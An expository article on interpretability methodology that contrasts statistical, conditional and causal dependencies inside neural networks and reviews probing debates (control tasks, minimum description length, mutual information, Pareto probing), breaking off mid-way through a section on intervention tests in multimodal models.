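# Telling real from spurious dependencies inside neural networks: probes, penalised structure search and validation tests

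## What counts as a dependency inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that govern those steps. The intermediate numbers that the steps produce for a given input are called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to explain how a network arrives at its output. Much of their work produces a graph in which the nodes are parts of the network and each arrow represents a claim that one part depends on another.

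Researchers want to know which connections inside a network matter for a given behaviour. Anyone can look up the weights of an open network, but the weights alone do not settle this because they show too many connections. Most current language models are transformers, whose parts all add their results to a shared vector called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream at any layer as the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of every earlier part. A late part therefore receives something from nearly everything before it.

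### Components, probes and interventions

A component is any internal part that a researcher treats as a node. It can be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer, or a subspace of the activations. Neurons make awkward nodes, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with learned features instead, which they usually get from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a longer list z with few non-zero entries, and a decoder D, which rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

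$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the error of the reconstruction plus a charge, set by λ, on the size of the entries in z. Each position in z is one feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a good reconstruction does not make the resulting set of features unique. In a graph of SAE features, then, the nodes are estimates as well as the arrows.

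A probe is a separate model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which a researcher runs a trained network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them, for instance the part of speech of each word. The network stays fixed. Belinkov's main reservation is that, because the probe is separate from the network, its accuracy measures what a classifier can extract from the activations, which the network's later layers may not use.

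In an intervention, the researcher overwrites part of the network's state in the middle of a run and lets the remaining steps proceed as usual. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a component S on an input x as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})),$$

where f is the network, M is some score computed from its output, and h̃ is the replacement value for S. Ablation removes a component's contribution or puts a fixed value in its place, commonly zero or the component's average. An interchange intervention takes the replacement from a run on a different input, so the component receives a value that it does sometimes have.

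### Three claims behind one arrow

A toy network makes it easier to see how much an arrow can claim. Its input has three parts. X is either −2 or 2, U and V are each either −1 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally common. Three units compute

A = X + U,  B = X + V,  C = 2A.

X drives both A and B, nothing connects A to B, and C reads only A.

The weakest claim is the statistical one that A predicts B over some set of inputs. In the toy network, the correlation between A and B is 0.8, and their signs match on every input. Someone who recorded only activations would have good reason to link A and B.

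The same input always gives the same activations, so activations vary only because the inputs do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical error in the field, therefore treats a network and a distribution of inputs together as a causal model. A researcher samples from this model by drawing an input, running the network and recording what happens. Changing the inputs can change the dependence without changing any weight, so a claim about a statistical edge is incomplete unless it states the set of inputs. For example, the correlation between A and B is zero on a collection where X is always 2. It is 1 where U and V always agree, and −1 where X is always 2 and U and V always disagree.

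Exact computation also causes a problem for measures of dependence in bits. According to *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026), the statistical dependence between a deterministic network's input and output is undefined unless one assumes some noise. For example, if A could take any real value, knowing it would fix C to infinitely many decimal places, which no finite number of bits can measure.

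A conditional claim requires that A still predict B once certain other components are known. *XION* (2026), a paper on anomalies in computer network traffic, places this kind of dependency between plain correlation and full causal inference. When X is fixed at 2 in the toy network, A and B can each be 1 or 3, and all four pairs are equally common, so knowing A doesn't help predict B. The A–B edge therefore disappears, but the A–C edge remains because A still determines C when X and B are known.

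Whether two components count as dependent depends on which other components the researcher conditions on. Given the whole input, every activation is a constant, so no conditional dependence remains. Conditioning on the wrong component can also create a dependence. Suppose units A and B are independent given X, and a fourth unit adds A and B together. Conditioning on both X and the sum makes A and B dependent, because subtracting A from the sum gives B. Statisticians call a common effect like this sum a collider.

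The causal claim is that changing A changes B. With X = −2, U = −1 and V = −1, the toy network gives A = −3, B = −3 and C = −6. An interchange intervention reruns the network on these inputs but sets A to 3, the value it takes when X = 2 and U = 1. B stays at −3, and C changes to 6.

| Claim | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: A predicts the other unit | Yes, correlation 0.8 | Yes, correlation 1 |
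| Conditional: A still predicts it at fixed X | No | Yes |
| Causal: changing A changes it | No | Yes |

The last two rows of the table are different claims, although they agree here. C predicts A as well as A predicts C, with or without knowledge of X, but overwriting C does not change A. In this case, only the intervention shows which way the arrow points. In the ladder of causal questions that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, statistical and conditional claims are both on the bottom rung because they come from observing the network as it runs. Claims about what happens when a component is changed are on the rung above, and evidence from the lower rung is not enough to justify them.

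Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer holds *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the finding would carry over to a new kind of attack. A causal edge is also relative to the inputs, the replacement value and the score M.

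### How a false edge arises

Sometimes the probe computes the relation itself. No unit in the toy network computes whether U and V agree. A flexible probe that receives A and B can compute this perfectly, because A equals B when U and V agree and differs from B by 2 when they do not. A probe that can only compare a weighted sum of A and B with a cut-off cannot do so. High accuracy from the flexible probe would thus reflect a calculation in the probe. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training examples, and control tasks with random labels test for this.

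*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment that trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. Probes on random networks can do this well because the words of a review already carry much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't show what the network has learned.

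A shared cause produces the A–B edge of the toy network. *Interpreting deep learning-based stellar mass estimation via causal analysis* (2025), an astronomy paper, states the general rule that a variable driving two others makes them statistically associated even with no link between them, and that the association disappears after conditioning on the driver. This works only if the researcher measured the driver. Joshi and colleagues describe how it fails for refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal, and a correlation between those two is as consistent with this explanation as with the activations causing the refusal.

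An indirect path is harder to detect because its effect can still appear under an intervention. Changing X from −2 to 2 raises C by 8, so X does affect C, but a direct arrow from X to C would be false because the whole effect runs through A. To test a single connection, researchers use path patching, which replaces only the value sent along one edge and leaves the sending component's other outputs unchanged. An edge can be defined as direct influence or as influence by any route, so two graphs of the same network can differ only because they use different definitions.

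Interventions introduce their own error when they put the network into states that no real input produces. In the toy network, A takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. Ablation would usually set A to its average, zero, which it never takes on real inputs. The interchange intervention above set A to 3, a value it does take, but combined it with B = −3, and on real inputs A and B never differ by more than 2. Suppose another unit, D, becomes active only when this difference exceeds 2. D is inactive on all eight inputs, but the intervention creates a difference of 6 and activates it. The researcher then records a causal edge from A to D that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

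*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) documents such departures from the natural range across many intervention methods. Some are harmless and others are not, depending on how the later layers respond to the unfamiliar region. A result from an off-range intervention can therefore still be valid, but it needs a check that the effect isn't like D's.

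A search that tries many structures will find some that fit by chance. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs. Even if none were related, a test with a 5% false positive rate would return about 25,000 edges. The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead fish while showing it photographs of people. Their analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT with random weights and 300 film reviews, and uncorrected tests again find correlations with sentiment. Correcting for the number of comparisons handles simple cases like this one. Searches over whole graphs have far more candidates, and complexity penalties such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are one way to reduce chance fits.

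Near-duplicate units are a problem even with unlimited data. In the toy network, A, B and C each predict the sign of X without error. A method that looks for the smallest set of units that predicts this sign will return just one of them, chosen by accidents of the procedure. The edge from that unit to the property reflects a real statistical dependency, but it would be wrong to conclude that this unit matters and the other two do not.

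*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a causal version of the same problem. X is now 0 or 1, A and B both copy it exactly, and the output Y is 1 whenever A or B is 1. A researcher wants a circuit, meaning a subgraph that accounts for the behaviour, and tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce Y perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both but leaves the other two tied. No penalty that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

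### Real dependencies that a test misses

The same network with two copies can also lead to the opposite error. Ablating either A or B alone leaves Y unchanged, because the other copy still carries the value. A researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, though removing both destroys the behaviour. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect, in which other pathways compensate for the removed part. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that if behaviour survives erasing a property from the activations, the network may still use that property through a redundant representation.

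Conditional tests miss these edges as well. Once either A or B is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of Y, so a graph built from these tests could omit both arrows. Methods that infer a graph from statistical independence normally assume that an independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph, which the astronomy paper calls faithfulness. Exact copies violate that assumption, and a network with many redundant parts may come close to violating it in many places.

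A different intervention reveals the missing edges. If we take an input with X = 0 and set A to 1, the value it has when X = 1, Y changes to 1. A therefore drives Y, and the same test shows that B does too. Of the candidate circuits, only the one with both units predicts all of these results. But the test creates a state with A = 1 and B = 0, which no input ever produces, so it runs the risk that unit D illustrates. In a network this small, we can see that the risk is harmless and work out which intervention will separate the two pathways. In a large network, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, finding interventions that separate the pathways is an open problem.

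## Part-of-speech probes: random labels and description length

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers who probed language models argued over how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. Much of the argument concerned one example, whether a network's activations carry each word's part of speech. The networks they studied are now of historical interest, but the researchers developed several ways to tell whether a probe reads a property from the activations or works it out itself.

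*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer chose the correct part-of-speech tag, out of 45, for 97.2% of words. This could mean that ELMo represents part of speech, or that its vectors make each word easy to recognise and the probe learned each word's usual tag from the training examples.

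### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the probe a control task, a second task that ELMo could not have learned. A word type is a distinct word, such as "dog", and its tokens are the occurrences of "dog" in the text. For each type, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and gave it to every token of that type. If "dog" got the preposition tag, it was labelled a preposition in every sentence.

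A probe can succeed at the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. It cannot do this for words that never appear in the training text, so its best expected score is the share of test tokens whose types appeared in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

A second control task covers dependency edges. The probe has to find each word's parent in a tree of grammatical relations. For example, a subject's parent is its verb. The answer is a position in the sentence, so random tags would not work. The control task instead assigns each word type one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

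Selectivity compares the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe, which computes softmax(Ah + b) from a word's activation vector h, with probes that add one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Their simplest probe for dependency edges was bilinear, scoring each candidate parent j of word i by the product of h_j, a learned matrix and h_i. The table gives their results for unconstrained probes, in per cent.

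| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real edges | Random edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable weights, while the hidden-layer probe has more than a million. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the hidden-layer probe's small advantage on real tags may come from this extra capacity.

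The results are less clear for dependency edges. The multilayer probes are three to five percentage points more accurate than the bilinear probe at finding a word's parent, but they predict parents assigned by random rules about as accurately. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and they accept that a researcher may want a multilayer probe for this task. Their text gives the unconstrained bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their results table lists 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for a bilinear probe trained with dropout. The case for the bilinear probe is therefore weaker than their text suggests.

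Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the real labels, so high accuracy alone does not rule out memorisation. But a probe that can memorise 92.8% of random labels need not memorise the real ones if they are easier to predict from the activations. Selectivity therefore does not separate the accuracy due to the network from the accuracy due to the probe.

### Which constraints raised selectivity

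Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. They reduced the rank of the weight matrices or the number of hidden units, trained on fewer sentences, penalised large weights (weight decay), stopped training early, and used dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training. Dropout was the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time. The table compares selectivity with no constraint, with moderate dropout, and with settings they picked by hand for both high accuracy and high selectivity.

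| Probe and task | No constraint | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tags | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, tags | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, tags | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Bilinear, edges | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, edges | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, edges | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Dropout helped the linear and bilinear probes but mostly failed for the multilayer ones. Early stopping did little for tags, though it made multilayer probes somewhat more selective on edges. The other constraints worked, but each only in a narrow range of settings. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-layer tag probe from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences helped with tags, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags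 than the random ones. On edges, training on fewer sentences reduced accuracy too much, and weight decay worked better.

The number of weights does not explain these results. With 10 hidden units, the one-layer probe has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter as many as the unconstrained linear probe, yet it gets 80.6% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. A penalty that counts parameters, such as the Bayesian information criterion, would penalise the linear probe more, even though it fits the random tags less well.

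Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe showed the same pattern, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang propose that the probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, which makes each word's identity easier to read.

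They also ran an untrained-network baseline, in which random recurrent layers processed ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this baseline, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. But the baseline's selectivity was only 20.6, so its vectors made memorising much easier than the second layer's did. The similar accuracies may therefore have different causes, and the small gap doesn't establish that the second layer learned almost nothing about part of speech. The experiment didn't test directly which information each probe used.

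Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, because they test whether a probe memorises word types. It is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, because the same sentence rarely occurs twice.

### Counting the probe in bits

A researcher who uses selectivity has to search for a good probe by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried to build the cost of the probe into the measurement. They imagine that Alice has the activations x and the labels y for n words, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them already have a probe that gives the label y a probability p(y|x), she can send the labels with

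$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A label that the probe considers certain costs nothing, and one that it gives a probability of one half costs one bit. This sum is also the loss that a probe minimises in ordinary training. Bob does not start with the probe, however, so Alice has to pay for that too. The total is the description length of the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels to send. Without a probe, they take 1,000 bits. With a simple probe, the labels take 300 bits and the probe takes 50 bits to describe, for a total of 350. With a flexible probe, the labels take 100 bits but the probe takes 600, for a total of 700. The simple probe gives the shorter message even though the flexible one predicts the labels better. If the labels were coin tosses, no scheme could average fewer than 1,000 bits, and a probe that memorised them all would only move those bits from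 the labels to the description of the probe.

The size of the dataset affects this result. If each probe still needs the same number of bits per label and the same number of bits to describe the probe itself, the flexible probe has the shorter total description length above 2,750 labels. At 10,000 labels, its total is 1,600 bits and the simple probe's is 3,050. Description lengths are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same number of labels.

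Voita and Titov measure the cost of the probe in two ways. In the variational code, the probe does not have fixed weights. Training produces a probability distribution β over the weights θ, and Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α. The length is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[C(\theta)].$$

C(θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the labels when the probe has weights θ, calculated with the earlier formula, and the second term averages this number over β. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far training has moved the weights from the prior. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds no bits. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training narrows the weight to a standard deviation of 1/8 around the same centre, that weight adds about 2.3 bits. A probe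 therefore takes more bits to describe when its weights must be set more precisely. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse probes, so training also removed units that would have added more bits to the probe's description than they saved in encoding the labels.

The online code avoids sending the weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels at the full rate. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n and there are K possible labels, the total is

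$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

For example, Alice might send 100 of the 1,000 binary labels at one bit each. If a probe trained on these gives every later label a probability of 0.8, the other 900 take about 0.32 bits each, for a total of about 390 bits. If a probe learns from few examples, most labels take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise needs many bits per label until late in the message. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block ended roughly twice as far into the data as the one before.

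They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the same real and random tags, using the unconstrained probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Description lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
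| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative. This is plausible, because word vectors without context identify a word well but cannot show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The real tags still have shorter codes. In Voita and Titov's results, the layer 0 codes for random tags are about 1.6 times as long as those for real tags with the variational code and 1.7 times as long with the online code. At the higher layers, they are between about 5.4 and 6.2 times as long. Voita and Titov describe the codes for random tags as at least twice as long, which does not hold at layer 0.

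The extra bits went into describing a larger probe. On layer 1, both probes began training with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. After pruning, the probe for real tags had 55 and 35 units left, and the one for random tags had 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had searched for small probes by hand, whereas the variational code prunes them during training.

Voita and Titov's strongest claim is that the results don't depend on the choice of probe. They tested ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on random tags than on real ones in eight of the ten settings, but the variational and online codes were both shorter for the real tags in all ten. At layer 1, the variational code for the real tags stayed between 82,000 and 85,000 bits. The codes for the random tags varied much more, with the online code ranging from 477,000 to 790,000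 bits. The choice of probe therefore affected the size of the gap between real and random tags, but not which had the shorter code.

Changing the random seed gave a similar result. With one seed, the probe tagged more accurately from layer 1 (97.48%) than from layer 2 (97.31%). With another, it tagged more accurately from layer 2 (97.48%) than from layer 1 (97.38%). Layer 1 had the shorter code with all five seeds, by a clear margin.

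Those five runs all used the same text, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different sample. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, derived limits on the error from a finite sample. If the limit for an ordinary probe's accuracy is B, the limit for the difference between that accuracy and the accuracy on a control task is 2B, because both scores are uncertain. The limit for the variational code is also B. For the online code, B is multiplied by a constant and by n/t₁, which is 1,000 when the first block is 0.1% of the data. These are worst-case guarantees, and online codes may vary less in practice, but a researcher with a small dataset has less mathematical assurance from the online code than from the variational one.

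On seven tasks, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For part of speech, with a larger dataset, the variational code was 209,000 bits for the trained first layer, 273,000 for the random first layer and 483,000 for the word vectors alone. Most of the reduction in code length relative to the word vectors thus came from mixing in the surrounding words, which random layers also do.

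The two codes agreed on part of speech but not on every other task. For coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the online code was shorter for the trained layer. The two codes also ranked ELMo's layers differently for named entities.

### The information-theoretic objection

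Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, attacked the premise that a good probe should be simple. They start from the usual description of probing as a measurement of how much information activations contain about a property. If R is the activation vector of a word and T its tag, information theory already has a quantity for this, the mutual information

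$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but any probe q gives an upper limit on it, because the probe's average loss H_q(T|R) is never below H(T|R). Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound on mutual information, so someone who wants to measure it should use the best probe available, however large. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false choice when they ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

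The argument then undermines the measurement itself. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to some data can never add information about anything else. A network's activations are a function of the sentence S. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. This is reasonable, because the possible vectors vastly outnumber the possible sentences. Under this assumption, some other function recovers the sentence from the activations. Applying the inequality in both directions to the network BERT gives

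$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle one must equal them too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. We know this before running any experiment, and a perfect probe would tell us only about the language. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so an untrained network that also gives every word in context a different vector would get the same score.

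Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as a baseline for real, imperfect probes. A control function c removes something from the activations R, such as all context. They then measure how much more information R gives about the labels T than c(R) does, which is the gain I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)). Their context-free baseline was fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. On part of speech, BERT gave more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages. The gain in English was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. On labels for dependency relations, BERT gave more information in all eleven languages, and the largest gain was 12.2%, in English.

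In the other six languages, the measured gain for part of speech was zero or negative. By the data-processing inequality, the true gain cannot be negative, so the negative values must be estimation errors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. This difficulty also limits the objection, because although the information is all there in principle, their best probes could not extract it from the treebanks they had.

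They also criticise control tasks directly. The perfect probe for random word labels is a lookup table that returns each training word's label and the most common label for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang found that a multilayer probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining clues that ELMo had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so a simpler probe was more likely to mislead.

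*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomly altering the activations are equivalent controls, both in theory and in experiments, so this part of the dispute matters less than it seems.

### Ease of extraction

The objection holds if "encode" means mutual information. A sentence contains its own grammar in the sense of the theorem, but a reader still has to work it out. Most people who probe networks want to know whether the network has already done some of that work. Pimentel and colleagues accept this point and recommend that future work define ease of extraction exactly. They mention a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt.

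Usable information is a definition of this kind. It fixes a family V of allowed probes and counts the bits that the best member saves:

$$I_V(R \to T) = H(T) - \min_{q \in V} H_q(T \mid R).$$

If V contains every possible probe, this equals mutual information. With a smaller set of probes, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and a function of the activations can contain more usable information than the activations do.

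For example, the units A = X + U and B = X + V in the previous section's toy network together determine whether U and V agree, which is one bit of information. The best linear probe on A and B saves no bits, because the averages of A and B are both zero whether or not U and V agree. A new unit that computes |A − B| is 0 when U and V agree and 2 when they do not, so a linear probe can read the answer from it. Adding this unit leaves mutual information at one bit but raises usable information for linear probes from zero to one bit.

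Every result is relative to V, so the choice of V has to be justified. Linear probes are a natural family if later parts of the network read activations in a roughly linear way. Even then, the measure shows what those parts could read, and testing whether they do read it requires an intervention.

Description length also measures ease of extraction, but it penalises complexity gradually, with no fixed cutoff. Its limitation, as in the invented example, is that comparisons between networks are informative only because the dataset is finite. As the number of labels grows, the number of bits per label needed to describe a probe of fixed size becomes negligible. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the total description length per label approaches H(T|R), which by the theorem is the same for any network that keeps sentences distinct.

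### Accuracy–complexity curves

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise another problem with description length in *Pareto Probing*. The variational code depends on the prior, so a researcher can choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a shorter code. They argue for showing the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, so that the result doesn't depend on a single weighting of the two.

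Their method trains many probes on the same activations and plots each by its complexity and accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. One network's activations are better than another's if their curve is higher at every level of complexity. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, which they advise publishing only alongside the curve.

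They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size. For multilayer probes, they shuffled the labels and recorded how well each probe memorised them. This resembles a control task, except that they shuffled labels among individual tokens, so "dog" could have different labels in different places, and measured accuracy on the training examples, because nothing learned from such labels carries over to new text.

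The curves show that preferring simple probes can mislead as much as preferring accurate ones. With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes did best on one-hot codes, which give each word type its own entry and contain no grammar. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText beat BERT on part of speech at every level of complexity. This is probably because the task is too easy. In English, looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy, so a probe mostly needs the word's identity.

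They therefore gave the probe a harder task, recovering the whole dependency tree of a sentence. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead, with 0.27 against BERT's 0.25. Part of the 2019 puzzle thus came from the choice of property, because a part-of-speech probe can do so well from word identity that a network's grammatical knowledge can add little.

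The curves still depend on how one measures complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues call this an open problem. Limiting a probe's rank restricts which functions it can represent, whereas penalising its nuclear norm only discourages some of them. Training on shuffled labels measures what a given type of probe can memorise in practice. Alignment maps involve a similar trade-off, since they can be flexible enough to match an algorithm to a network that never learned it.

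### Random labels also test the network

Hewitt and Liang had assumed that performance on random labels reflects the probe, because no network could have learned those labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on a small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a transformer language model. They used a linear probe (logistic regression), a multilayer probe, and a third method that keeps GPT-2's weights fixed, learns a set of vectors to place before the input, and has GPT-2 itself predict the label. They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The numbers are accuracies in per cent.

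| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Multilayer probes of the same design reached 69.58% accuracy on random tags with the trained network and 45.71% with the untrained one. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. A probe has to identify a word to recall its random label, and some activations make that easier than others.

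Earlier results already showed signs of this. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the code for random tags more than doubled between layer 0 and layer 2 of ELMo with the same type of probe. The effect can also go in the other direction. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored about four and a half points higher on random tags with the untrained baseline than with ELMo's first layer. Their baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues reset every parameter of GPT-2. This probably explains why words were easy to recognise in the untrained ELMo baseline but hard to recognise in the untrained GPT-2.

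The two kinds of control can also rank methods in opposite orders. By selectivity on the trained network, the learned prompt is the worst of the three, at 19.80, and logistic regression is the best, at 40.81. On the untrained network, the learned prompt barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58%, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues prefer to judge the methods by the untrained network. They say they don't know why the prompt works so well on the trained network and so badly on the untrained one. Noise in the untrained network may prevent the prompt from learning. If so, its failure there is weak evidence about how much it could compute when attached to a trained network.

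Low selectivity can thus come from a flexible probe or from activations that make words easy to identify. A researcher can compare different probes on the same network, or different networks with the same probe, but if both differ, the difference in selectivity has no clear meaning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept the real labels in its sentiment experiment and used 100 untrained copies of BERT as the control. Using 100 copies instead of one shows how much an untrained network's score varies by chance, which allows a statistical test. This control also works for properties of whole texts, such as the sentiment of a review, where random labels for word types do not apply.

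## Probes and correlations checked by intervention

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe finds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined probes with interventions in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, to test whether models trained on both images and text rely on what they learned from images when they reason about text alone. Probes were almost perfectly accurate on two of the models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but the interventions gave very different results.

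Chameleon converts images into tokens and processes them together with text tokens. BAGEL has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, and the two share a language model. In each model, Zhang and colleagues looked for a direction that separates text from images. If μ_text and μ_visual are the average vectors for text and images, this vision–language axis is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\|\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}\|}.$$

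For Chameleon, they averaged the entries in the model's table of token vectors. For BAGEL, they averaged activations at text and image positions, separately for each path and layer. They then removed the axis from each activation vector h while the model worked on a text-only problem:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h^{\top}v)\,v.$$

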